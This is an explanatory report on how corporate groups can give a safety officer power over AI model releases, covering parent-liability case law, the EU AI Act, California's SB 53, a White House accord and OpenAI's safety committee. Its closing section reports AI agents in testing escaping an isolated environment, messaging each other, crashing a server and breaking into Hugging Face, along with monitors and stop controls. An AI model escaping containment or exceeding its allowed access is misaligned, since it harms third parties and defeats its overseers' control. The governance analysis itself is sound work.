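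Under section 144 of the Delaware law, the parent can also protect a transaction with the venture by having a committee of disinterested directors approve it, by winning a vote of the disinterested shareholders, or by showing that it is fair. These steps would be slow in the week before a launch, so it is easier to make the partner accept the officer's veto when the venture is founded, as a condition of getting the model.

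The founding agreement should also settle what happens if the owners can't agree. Magid and colleagues describe a litigation-finance company with two equal managing members, each of whom had to consent to every action. When they fell out, the company had no way to break the deadlock, and in March 2026 a court ordered its dissolution. If a joint venture holds model weights, its owners should agree in advance who must delete them when the venture ends. Otherwise the partner may leave with a copy that the officer no longer has the right to control.

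### Does control make the parent liable?

Lawyers sometimes advise a parent company to stay out of a subsidiary's safety decisions, because a parent that controls them may have to pay for safety failures. The leading American case, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), partly supports this advice. The government wanted a parent to help pay for cleaning up a Michigan chemical plant that its subsidiary had owned. The US Supreme Court held that neither ownership nor shared directors made the parent liable. A parent could monitor performance, supervise budgets and set general policies without becoming responsible for the plant. It would be directly liable under the federal clean-up law only if it had operated the plant itself, by directing work that specifically concerned pollution.

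In *Bestfoods*, the Court sent the case back to the lower courts to examine the role of the parent's director of governmental and environmental affairs, who had no position at the subsidiary but played a large part in deciding how the plant handled toxic risks. A group safety officer who designs the Irish company's filter and decides how it responds to incidents would have a role much like his. However, the Court was interpreting a single environmental law, and courts would not necessarily apply the same test to an injury caused by an AI model.

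British courts look at what the parent did. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), more than 1,800 Zambian villagers sued the owner of a copper mine and its British parent, Vedanta, claiming that the mine had poisoned their water. The UK Supreme Court let the claim against Vedanta go ahead. A parent can owe a duty of care to outsiders if it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant part of a subsidiary's work. In published material, Vedanta had taken responsibility for environmental standards across the group and for training and monitoring to enforce them. The court added that a parent might be liable if it claimed to supervise a subsidiary but didn't.

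In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), the same court let Nigerian communities sue Shell's parent company over oil spills. It said that issuing group-wide policies can create a duty, and that no special test applies to parent companies. Both rulings came at an early stage and established only that the claims were arguable. Vedanta later settled without admitting liability.

These cases are a weaker argument against a veto than they first appear, because a parent is most exposed when its officer orders or approves something that then hurts people. Blocking a release may cost the subsidiary money, but it usually leaves no injured users to sue. The risk to the parent comes from the releases its officer lets through, especially after a careless review. This is another reason to have the Irish chief executive certify that the model is safe, and to have the officer decide only whether to object.

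An AI developer that has published a safety framework may also be unable to stay out of a joint venture's safety decisions. If the framework promises that the developer tests every model before release, but nobody at the parent checks the joint venture's models, the parent has made the kind of public claim that counted against Vedanta without making those models any safer.

### The duty to oversee

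Directors can also be liable for failing to monitor. In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting legal violations to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the principle in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). According to Potter Anderson's summary of that case, the bank AmSouth and a wholly owned subsidiary paid $40 million in fines after an investigation into, among other things, whether employees had failed to report suspicious transactions. Shareholders sued the parent's directors and lost because the bank's reporting system was reasonable, even though it had failed. Directors are liable only if they made no real attempt to create such a system or knowingly ignored the information they received from it.

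Few plaintiffs can prove that, but some boards do have no system at all for their company's most important risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. An AI developer whose board never hears about dangerous models in the company's subsidiaries would be in a similar position if the danger involved a breach of law. Courts have been much less willing to hold directors liable for misjudging a purely commercial risk.

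The Court of Chancery held in January 2023 that officers have the same duty within their own area. The case was against David Fairhurst, formerly head of personnel at McDonald's, whom shareholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment. An officer has to collect information about their field and report serious warning signs to those above them, and is liable only for acting in bad faith. For a group safety officer, that field is safety in all five companies. If the joint venture stops sending reports and the officer knowingly allows it, both the officer and the directors could face a claim. *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* (Rutz, 2026) reports a major opinion in January 2026 that let another oversight case about sexual misconduct proceed.

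A parent that acts therefore risks claims from people harmed by a model its officer approved, from partners who lose business, and perhaps from a German subsidiary seeking compensation. A parent that does nothing risks shareholder suits over failed oversight, claims based on its published promises, and the harm itself. The parent's directors face little legal risk for being cautious. Gad Weiss, writing for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), argues that even in an ordinary company, directors can defend safety measures as good for long-term value. Courts would probably apply the business judgment rule, under which judges don't second-guess informed decisions made in good faith.

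Weiss is more skeptical about formal control as a remedy, and raises two problems that a well-drafted veto does not solve. Investors and suppliers of computing power can still press a company to release a model, whoever holds the legal right to stop it. People chosen for their commitment to safety may also know less about the product than those who built it.

### When the officer and the Irish board disagree

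Suppose the Irish board votes for Monday's release, and the officer forbids it because the filter failed the Polish test. The Irish company's constitution requires the parent's written consent for any release, and the parent has authorized the officer to give or refuse it. The Irish directors can ask the parent's board for an override, but they must hold the model back until they get one. They have a duty to follow the constitution, but they can record that they think the officer is wrong.

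If the directors release the model anyway, the parent can ask a court for an injunction and start removing them. Neither step would necessarily cancel contracts that customers had already signed, because under Irish law a director's breach of duty does not by itself invalidate a contract. The US company's right under the licence to suspend access is therefore the most useful remedy over a weekend.

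Without the clause in the constitution, the officer's refusal on Friday is only advice. To make it binding, the officer would have to get the parent, as sole shareholder, to pass a special resolution that day directing the Irish company to wait. If the chief executive who signs for the parent is the one pushing for the launch, the officer will not get that resolution. The Irish directors might still decide for themselves that releasing a model against the group safety officer's advice is bad for their company.

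Stopping a launch can also threaten the company's survival. If the Irish company needs the launch to pay its debts, its directors must start to consider the interests of its creditors, who gain nothing from safety elsewhere in the group. The parent can ease this conflict by promising to fund the company while the model is on hold.

In the reverse case, the officer has no objection and the parent's chief executive wants to release the model, but the Irish board refuses. The officer's consent doesn't oblige anyone to release it. The parent can try a special resolution or appoint new directors, but the new directors will owe the same duties to the Irish company, and no shareholder can order directors to break the law. The Irish company may also have its own duties under EU rules on AI, so the board may have a legal reason to refuse.

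If the parent forces the release through and Polish users then break into a network, the parent will have made the release decision itself, so it would struggle to argue that it was only a shareholder. *Vedanta* doesn't bind an Irish court, but the court might well find it persuasive.

A chief executive who doesn't want that fight could leave the Irish board alone and have the US operating company sell the model directly to customers in Europe. A clause requiring the officer's consent would not stop this, because the officer has already agreed. The group could prevent it by barring all its companies from supplying a market where the local board has refused a release on safety grounds, until the officer has examined the board's evidence and answered it in writing.

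## What AI laws and agreements require, and of which company

The Irish directors have a stronger reason to refuse a release if the law makes their own company responsible for the model. The EU's AI Act places the duties for a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks, mainly on its provider. The provider is the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. In a group, one company often trains a model that another sells, so the definition can seem to fit both.

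### Which company is the provider

The European Commission (2025) has issued guidelines on who counts as the provider. Its examples involve "actor A" and "actor B" rather than companies in the same group, and it expects a case-by-case assessment. For the hypothetical developer, they suggest these answers:

| Arrangement | Probable provider of the model |
| --- | --- |
| The US operating company trains the model and sells it to Europeans under its own name | US company |
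| The US company trains a model on behalf of the Irish company, which sells it under its own name | Irish company |
| The US company supplies its model to the Irish company, which builds it into a chatbot | US company |
| The US company supplies its model to the joint venture outside the EU, and the venture sells a product containing it in the EU | US company |
| The same, but the US company has clearly ruled out any use of the model in the EU | Joint venture |

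A US company that sells directly to Europeans must first appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The Irish company could take that role without becoming the provider. If the Irish company builds the chatbot, it may be the provider of the chatbot, which the Act treats as an AI system with its own rules.

A group could also make the Irish company the provider by having it commission the model. The Irish company would then have the provider's duties, even though it might have 40 employees and no access to the training data, while the people able to carry out those duties worked in America.

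The US company's licence to the joint venture might rule out European use because nobody has tested the model in most European languages. If the venture sells there anyway, it becomes the provider, although it knows less about the model than the company that trained it. The exclusion moves legal responsibility to the venture without making the model safer, so the group safety officer should check whether the venture sells anywhere the licence excludes.

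A company can also become a provider by modifying somebody else's model, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is roughly the large-scale risk that comes with the most capable models, and the Act presumes it in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training's computing power, a threshold the Commission acknowledges few modifications meet. But further training that costs very little can make a model refuse far fewer requests, so the indicator could miss the change that would worry a safety officer most. The rule also applies only to a company that is not acting on the original provider's behalf, so a sister company that retrains the model on the US company's instructions may not count as a separate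 provider.

These duties can apply even if the group keeps a model internal. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If an unreleased model decides which European customers lose their accounts, a company in the group may already have legal duties as its provider, and an officer who reviews only releases would not notice.

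### What the EU's Code asks of the provider

Passador (2025), in *The EU AI Act's Silent Impact on Corporate Roles*, points out that the AI Act prescribes what a company must do without allocating responsibility inside the company. The Act treats a company as a single unit, but large firms divide compliance among several specialised roles.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills much of this gap. It is optional, and providers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter for models with systemic risk, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), divides responsibility among four sets of people. A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk. The executives who run research and products are responsible for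 the risk and manage the response to serious incidents. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work and conducts risk assessments. The head of internal audit, or someone similar, reports to the board on whether the whole arrangement is adequate. A company with this structure is presumed to have met the measure, and small companies may use a simpler version.

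The monitoring executive is the Code's closest equivalent to a group safety officer. This person must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business activities that may create the risk. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view of data protection officers in the X-FAB case.

The Code also requires boards to check whether everyone responsible for systemic risk has enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because an officer without any can't run tests independently of the product team. A board that took this duty seriously might have questioned a flat compliance budget like TD Bank's.

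The measure does not require product managers to consult the monitoring executive before a release or to respond if the executive objects, and it does not give the executive power to stop anything. The Code also offers the executive little protection from dismissal. It lists not retaliating against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks as one sign of a healthy risk culture. That might help an officer who has reported such risks to a regulator, but not one who has only displeased the chief executive.

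The safety officer may have some practical power to delay a release. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier case for the model's safety, it must complete a full risk assessment and update its report before it offers the changed version. An officer who conducts the assessment can refuse to call it finished, though the chief executive can then give the job to someone else unless the company's own rules prevent this. The Code treats a report as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's governance procedures require, so a group could make this power formal by adding the officer's approval to those procedures.

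### One signatory, several companies

A group that signs the Code through one company still has to decide which company's board will provide the oversight. The Code defines the management body as an organ appointed under national law, which suggests the Irish board if the Irish company is the provider and the signatory. But the Code also allows another suitable independent body to provide the oversight and lets signatories adapt the roles to their structure, so a committee of the parent's board could probably do it. The Irish directors would then need a right to see that committee's papers, because their company would still have to answer to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that receives the reports.

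The Code's reporting rules indirectly make it necessary to monitor the whole group. A signatory must update its report on a model if people start using the model in materially different ways, or if a serious incident or near miss undermines the case that the model is safe. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. "Model" covers versions with few or no safeguards as well as the standard one. If the government-sales company gives a customer a version with a weaker filter, the US company needs to know about that version to report properly on its model.

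A signatory must send its first report on an incident to the AI Office within two days if its model has contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to people's health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

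Suppose the joint venture learns that someone has used the model to break into a power company, and tells the US company eight days later. If the venture's knowledge counts as the group's, the US company has missed the deadline before hearing of the attack. The Code does not settle whether it counts, so the group would be wise to assume that it does and require every company to notify the officer within a day, including on weekends.

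The Commission's powers to request information, examine models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. A recall can stop a model even if everyone in the group wants to keep selling it. But a recall comes after the model is on the market, and the Commission would probably know less about the model than the officer knew before its release.

### California counts the group's revenue

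The EU's rules apply mostly to the company that places a model on the market, whereas California's apply to the one that trained it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

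In the example, the US operating company trained the model. Suppose it earned $320 million last year, the Irish company $100 million, the government-sales company $60 million and the joint venture $45 million. The US company is below the limit by itself, but the group's total is $525 million, so the US company is a large frontier developer. All of the joint venture's revenue counts, although the parent owns only 51% of it, because affiliates are defined by control. If the parent and the partner had equal shares and neither controlled the venture, the total would fall to $480 million and the US company would no longer be a large frontier developer.

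The Irish company's revenue brings the US company closer to the limit, but counting an affiliate's revenue does not make the affiliate a frontier developer. To "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party, and the definition leaves unclear whether a sister company is a third party. If so, the US company deploys the model by licensing it to the joint venture. Otherwise, deployment begins when the venture makes the model available to a customer, and the company deploying it may not be the frontier developer.

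The officer's mandate should also be broader than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The law limits this to foreseeable and material risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The filter in the Irish example is meant to stop people from getting help with break-ins, and someone who directs the model step by step might fall outside the definition. An officer who monitored only the risks SB 53 covers could therefore ignore the failed Polish test.

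A group can probably write one safety framework for both California and the EU. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, draws on the EU Code and SB 53 and has a section on responsibility for risk. The group would still have to name the company responsible in each place. OpenAI, for example, names one company for California and another for the EU.

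### The case for regulating the developer

SB 53 covers developers based on a fact about a model, and classes some of them as large based on a fact about the group. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes relying mainly on facts about the developer. In its example, a law would cover any individual or entity that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general AI.

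They argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Much of the o1 models' ability came from longer computation while answering a question, which a threshold on training compute does not count. Training compute is also hard to count, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data.

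Some risks do not come from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. The last risk is directly relevant to a group safety officer, and a law that regulated only the properties of models would not prevent it, just as a law that regulated only the properties of oil wells would not have stopped BP from downgrading its safety function.

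Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a powerful model that can work independently but has no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such information. In a group, the US operating company might hold the first model and the government-sales company the second. Each company could review its own model carefully and find nothing wrong, so somebody has to look at both. This supports having a group officer more than it supports any particular way of measuring compute.

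One objection is that developers could avoid the law by splitting their spending among several companies. Three subsidiaries that each spent $400 million would all stay below the $1 billion limit, though the group spent $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that existing law can already deal with this, through tools such as veil piercing and the tests of common control in banking. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because so few firms are at the frontier. They are probably right about crude evasion, but courts pierce the veil only in unusual cases, and usually after something has gone wrong. It is therefore safer for the statute to count affiliates' spending, as California does with revenue. Their sample wording doesn't do this, although elsewhere they allow for regulating closely related companies together.

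They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers too small for the law to cover. They maintain that the biggest developers would still create distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for the other developers. For example, if a parent company sells its 51% of a joint venture and the venture keeps a copy of the weights, the venture might spend so little on research that the law no longer covers it, even though it still has the same model.

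A corporate group is not a legal person, so a law aimed at the developer also has to name someone who can be sued or fined. It could put the duty on the parent, on the company that trains the models, or on every affiliate. The parent is the natural choice for a duty to monitor, since it can replace the subsidiaries' directors. Ball and Ramakrishnan list a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board among the requirements a law might impose, somewhere between simple disclosure and the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. They don't endorse this requirement, and they leave open whether such an officer could block a decision.

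### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short agreement. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk also signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

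News reports differ about which company Musk signed for. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* names xAI, while CNA lists the social media platform X. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes xAI as now part of SpaceX, and SpaceX was the company represented at a follow-up meeting in December. The difference matters because each signatory promised to give a committee of its board a role in safety. A committee of SpaceX's board would oversee AI from the parent company, alongside rockets and satellites, while a committee inside xAI would be closer to the models but easier for the parent to replace.

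The accord describes four "layers" of controls and audits. First, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, for instance to make sure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that any problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company deals with their findings.

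The internal team's task under the accord is to "ensure" that the company fixes problems, which is more than giving advice. A group safety officer in charge of the team could argue that the Irish company must fix the filter before it releases the model. But the accord gives the team no stated power to hold a release, so the officer would need the board committee's help if the chief executive disagreed. It is also unclear how far the controls reach, because each company is asked to take responsibility for its own technology, but the accord doesn't deal separately with subsidiaries or joint ventures that use it.

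Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Robin Jia, a computer scientist interviewed by NEPM, doubted that anyone should trust self-policing so much. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. NEPM also pointed out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

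The accord could still count in court against a signatory that neglected its joint venture, as Vedanta's public statements counted against Vedanta. It is uncertain how much weight a judge would give the accord, and that would depend on what else the company had published.

The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said after a meeting on December 3 that they would form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. According to a Brazilian report, TNOnline's *EUA*, they are to coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and stressed the need for standards for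 auditing the controls.

The auditors are due to start a month before the minimum standards are ready. They can examine whether a company follows its own rules, but at first they may have no common standard for judging whether those rules are good enough. The accord also asks only for an "independent" auditor or evaluator. It would be useful to add the Code's test of independence, which excludes assessors who depend financially on the signatory or on its subsidiaries and associates. Without that test, an auditor who earned most of its income from a developer's subsidiary might still satisfy the accord.

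### What the officer could do on Monday

Suppose the group has adopted both the Code's division of responsibility and the accord, and the group safety officer holds the monitoring role in each. The officer should have the American test results well before the Irish company's release on Monday, along with the staff and computing power to run the Polish test. When the filter fails that test, the officer can take the result to the board committee.

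The officer still lacks the kind of right to be consulted that data protection officers have. The Code's division of responsibility and the accord both call for monitoring, but neither requires the Irish managers to ask for the officer's advice on the release, wait for it or answer it, and neither gives the officer a veto. If the committee doesn't meet before Monday and the chief executive wants to go ahead, the officer can stop the release only with a power that the group has created, such as a consent clause in the Irish company's constitution or an approval right like OpenAI's.

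Lawmakers could require companies to give the safety officer a veto, as EU medicines law does for the qualified person, but they would first need something like an approved specification for AI models. A duty to consult the officer, with a deadline and a signed answer, would be easier to write into law.

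## OpenAI: a parent's committee with an approval right over its subsidiary

At OpenAI, a committee of the parent's directors has the right to approve the subsidiary's actions on safety, including model releases. The committee has formally asked for a delay at least twice, and OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general to keep the arrangement. Outsiders know little about how the committee works from week to week, and a serious incident in July 2026 made people ask how much it is told.

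### The four entities

The parent is a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., founded in Delaware in 2015 and now known as the OpenAI Foundation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.

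| Entity | Role | Who oversees safety there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit parent, controls the PBC | Its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| OpenAI Group PBC | The for-profit company | Its own board and the Foundation's committee |
| OpenAI OpCo LLC | Answers for California's SB 53 | The Foundation's committee, if the PBC or the Foundation controls it |
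| OpenAI Ireland Limited | Provider of OpenAI's models in the EU | Its own board for EU purposes, and probably the Foundation's committee |

The Foundation held 26% of the PBC's shares when the restructuring closed, worth about $130 billion, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and also lets it remove them.

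Other shareholders own most of the PBC, so its directors normally couldn't just follow the Foundation's wishes on safety. OpenAI dealt with this in the PBC's charter, which requires the directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. An investor who lost money on a postponed launch would have a hard time arguing that the directors should have considered the loss.

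### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI needed to get its restructuring past the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. Its December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California reviewed the plans for about a year and agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets them out in detail. The Delaware Department of Justice announced similar terms in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and called the Safety and Security Committee a "critical decision maker".

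The committee began with much less power. OpenAI announced it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later and now chairs it. By the time of the restructuring, the committee was approving decisions as well as advising on them, and the memorandum requires this to continue.

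Paragraph 9 gives the committee oversight of safety and security practices for developing and deploying models at the Foundation "and its controlled affiliates". That includes the PBC, and should include the Irish company and the joint venture that OpenAI announced in May 2026, since OpenAI was to keep control of the venture. Oversight would probably not extend to a venture in which OpenAI was a minority partner, even if that venture held a copy of the model weights.

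The same paragraph requires the Foundation and the PBC to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model's risk is below the threshold at which OpenAI's own rules would block the release. Without that clause, executives could answer any objection by showing that the model had tested below the threshold.

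Paragraph 7 lists six decisions the PBC can't make without the Foundation's written approval, including changing the mission, selling the company and creating new shares that carry a vote on directors. These reserved matters protect the Foundation's control of the PBC. Releasing a model is not one of them, so the committee's power over releases depends on the separate contract. The memorandum doesn't specify how much evidence the committee needs for a halt, how long a halt can last or whether anyone can override it. The contract may specify these terms, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

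It is also unclear how a halt would bind the Irish company. The contract is between the Foundation and the PBC, and the Irish company's directors owe their duties to that company. The PBC would have to impose the halt itself, either through whatever control it has over the Irish company or by withholding the model.

A disagreement would be harder to resolve if the Irish board refused a release that the committee had approved. This might happen because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes the Irish board responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework doesn't specify whose decision would prevail. OpenAI presents material changes to the framework to both bodies, so they should at least be working from the same rules.

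### Information, staff and protection from change

Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but cannot sit on the PBC's. Paragraph 10 lets him attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer. He receives whatever the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are sent about safety. This gives him a good view of what the directors know, but he won't learn through his observer rights about problems that executives never report to them.

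Paragraph 13 should prevent a budget squeeze like the one at TD Bank. The PBC must provide the staff, models and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so on paper the Foundation can set its own budget at the PBC's expense. The PBC can't end this agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

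The committee's power is also harder to remove than that of BP's safety function, which a new chief executive could downgrade alone. The Foundation must notify the California Attorney General before any material change to the committee's authority, so an OpenAI executive who wanted to abolish the committee would have to deal with the state as well as the board. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes under it. The approval contract is less protected, because OpenAI only has to send the Attorney General any material amendment "promptly", which could be after it has taken effect.

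### How advice reaches the committee

OpenAI's main internal adviser on severe risks is its Safety Advisory Group. Two documents describe the group's work. The *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and last revised in April 2025, is OpenAI's own policy on severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is a narrower document for regulators in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the newer framework that the older one was still the foundation of its approach.

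The Preparedness Framework makes the advisory group responsible for judging which threats matter, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the newer framework, the group's recommendations inform a written justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable. The justification must also cover foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. If the risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. The committee then carries out what Kolter has called a "final review".

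This resembles a data protection officer's right to be consulted, but the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't name the executive who accepts the remaining risk. It leaves further detail on deployment decisions to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, and doesn't require a signed answer when that executive rejects the group's advice. If the committee saw only the final justification, it might not learn that the group had wanted a different decision.

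### Two requests for delay

When Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, he described the committee's work. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the trial transcript, in which he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model, and that nobody had pushed back.

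Outsiders rarely get sworn evidence that a safety veto is in use. The testimony also suggests that the committee often doesn't need to refuse approval. If a release has to wait for its review, the committee can delay the launch by asking for more data, without having to declare the model unsafe.

It is less clear whether the committee would prevail if executives opposed it. We know of no public case in which it insisted on a halt that executives openly opposed. The public also doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Executives may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because the delays caused them little trouble.

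### Part-time members and an unpublished contract

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain published a point-by-point check of OpenAI's commitments by five people from two advocacy organizations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. Relying largely on Kolter's testimony, they counted the committee's power to halt releases as a commitment OpenAI had kept. Most of their criticism was about whether the committee could use that power well.

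The committee consists of part-time board members, and no public evidence was found that the Foundation had its own staff for overseeing the PBC. The Foundation had announced its first full-time hires only that March. CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders, plans to spend at least $1 billion* lists a finance chief, a head of life sciences and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who was to lead work on AI safety. *Not For Private Gain* describes Zaremba's job as running a portfolio of grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

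The Foundation could demand staff under paragraph 13, so its board would be partly responsible for any shortage. But those staff would be employees of the PBC, checking the work of their own managers. Even the lawyer who signed the memorandum for the nonprofit was deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo.

When the coalition wrote, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board. The coalition counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*), lead companies that are OpenAI customers.

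Some overlap is useful, because directors who sit on the PBC's board hear about its plans early. On safety issues, directors also have much the same duty on both boards, since the PBC's charter requires them to consider only the mission. But somebody first has to decide that an issue is about safety. A launch date or a computing budget can look like ordinary business until something goes wrong, and a director with a stake in the business has a reason to see it that way.

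The coalition's complaint about definitions may therefore be its most important one. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security", so nobody outside knows which decisions need the committee's approval. The coalition asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI could answer much of this by publishing the relevant clauses. The California Attorney General is entitled to a copy of the approval contract, so the state should know more than the public.

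The Foundation's finances add another pressure. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern in 2025 that the warrant might bias the committee toward speed. The effect is probably weaker because the warrant benefits the charity rather than the directors personally.

### The Hugging Face incident

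On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain relied mostly on OpenAI's own reports and press coverage to reconstruct what people at OpenAI had known.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | Separate AI agents were exchanging messages | They did not understand the significance |
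| June 27 | Suspicious activity came from a test of the models | Responders advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| July 4–7 | Agents had crashed an internal server | OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing |
| After the attack | Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 | OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible |

The responders could have recommended a stop in June, and whoever restarted the tests on July 7 could have kept them paused. OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it has acknowledged that they did not run on these tests.

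It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs, or whether it had any part in the decision to resume. After the incident, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. As of September 2026, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

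If someone had told the committee in June, it probably would have had the authority to stop the tests, since it oversees model development and can require measures to reduce risk. But the strongest measure that paragraph 11 mentions is halting a release, and OpenAI was using these models internally. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight, while the Preparedness Framework covers it more broadly. An executive who wanted to keep testing could have argued, with some basis, that the tests were outside the committee's authority.

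A board committee would be far too slow to stop an attack already under way. OpenAI has since built faster controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI announced in November that it could stop a model's output in research within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that training would stop automatically if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet. The 35 seconds start with the instruction, so someone with the authority to give it must be available.

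OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and more money for stopping misbehaving models quickly. Bonta still sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations.

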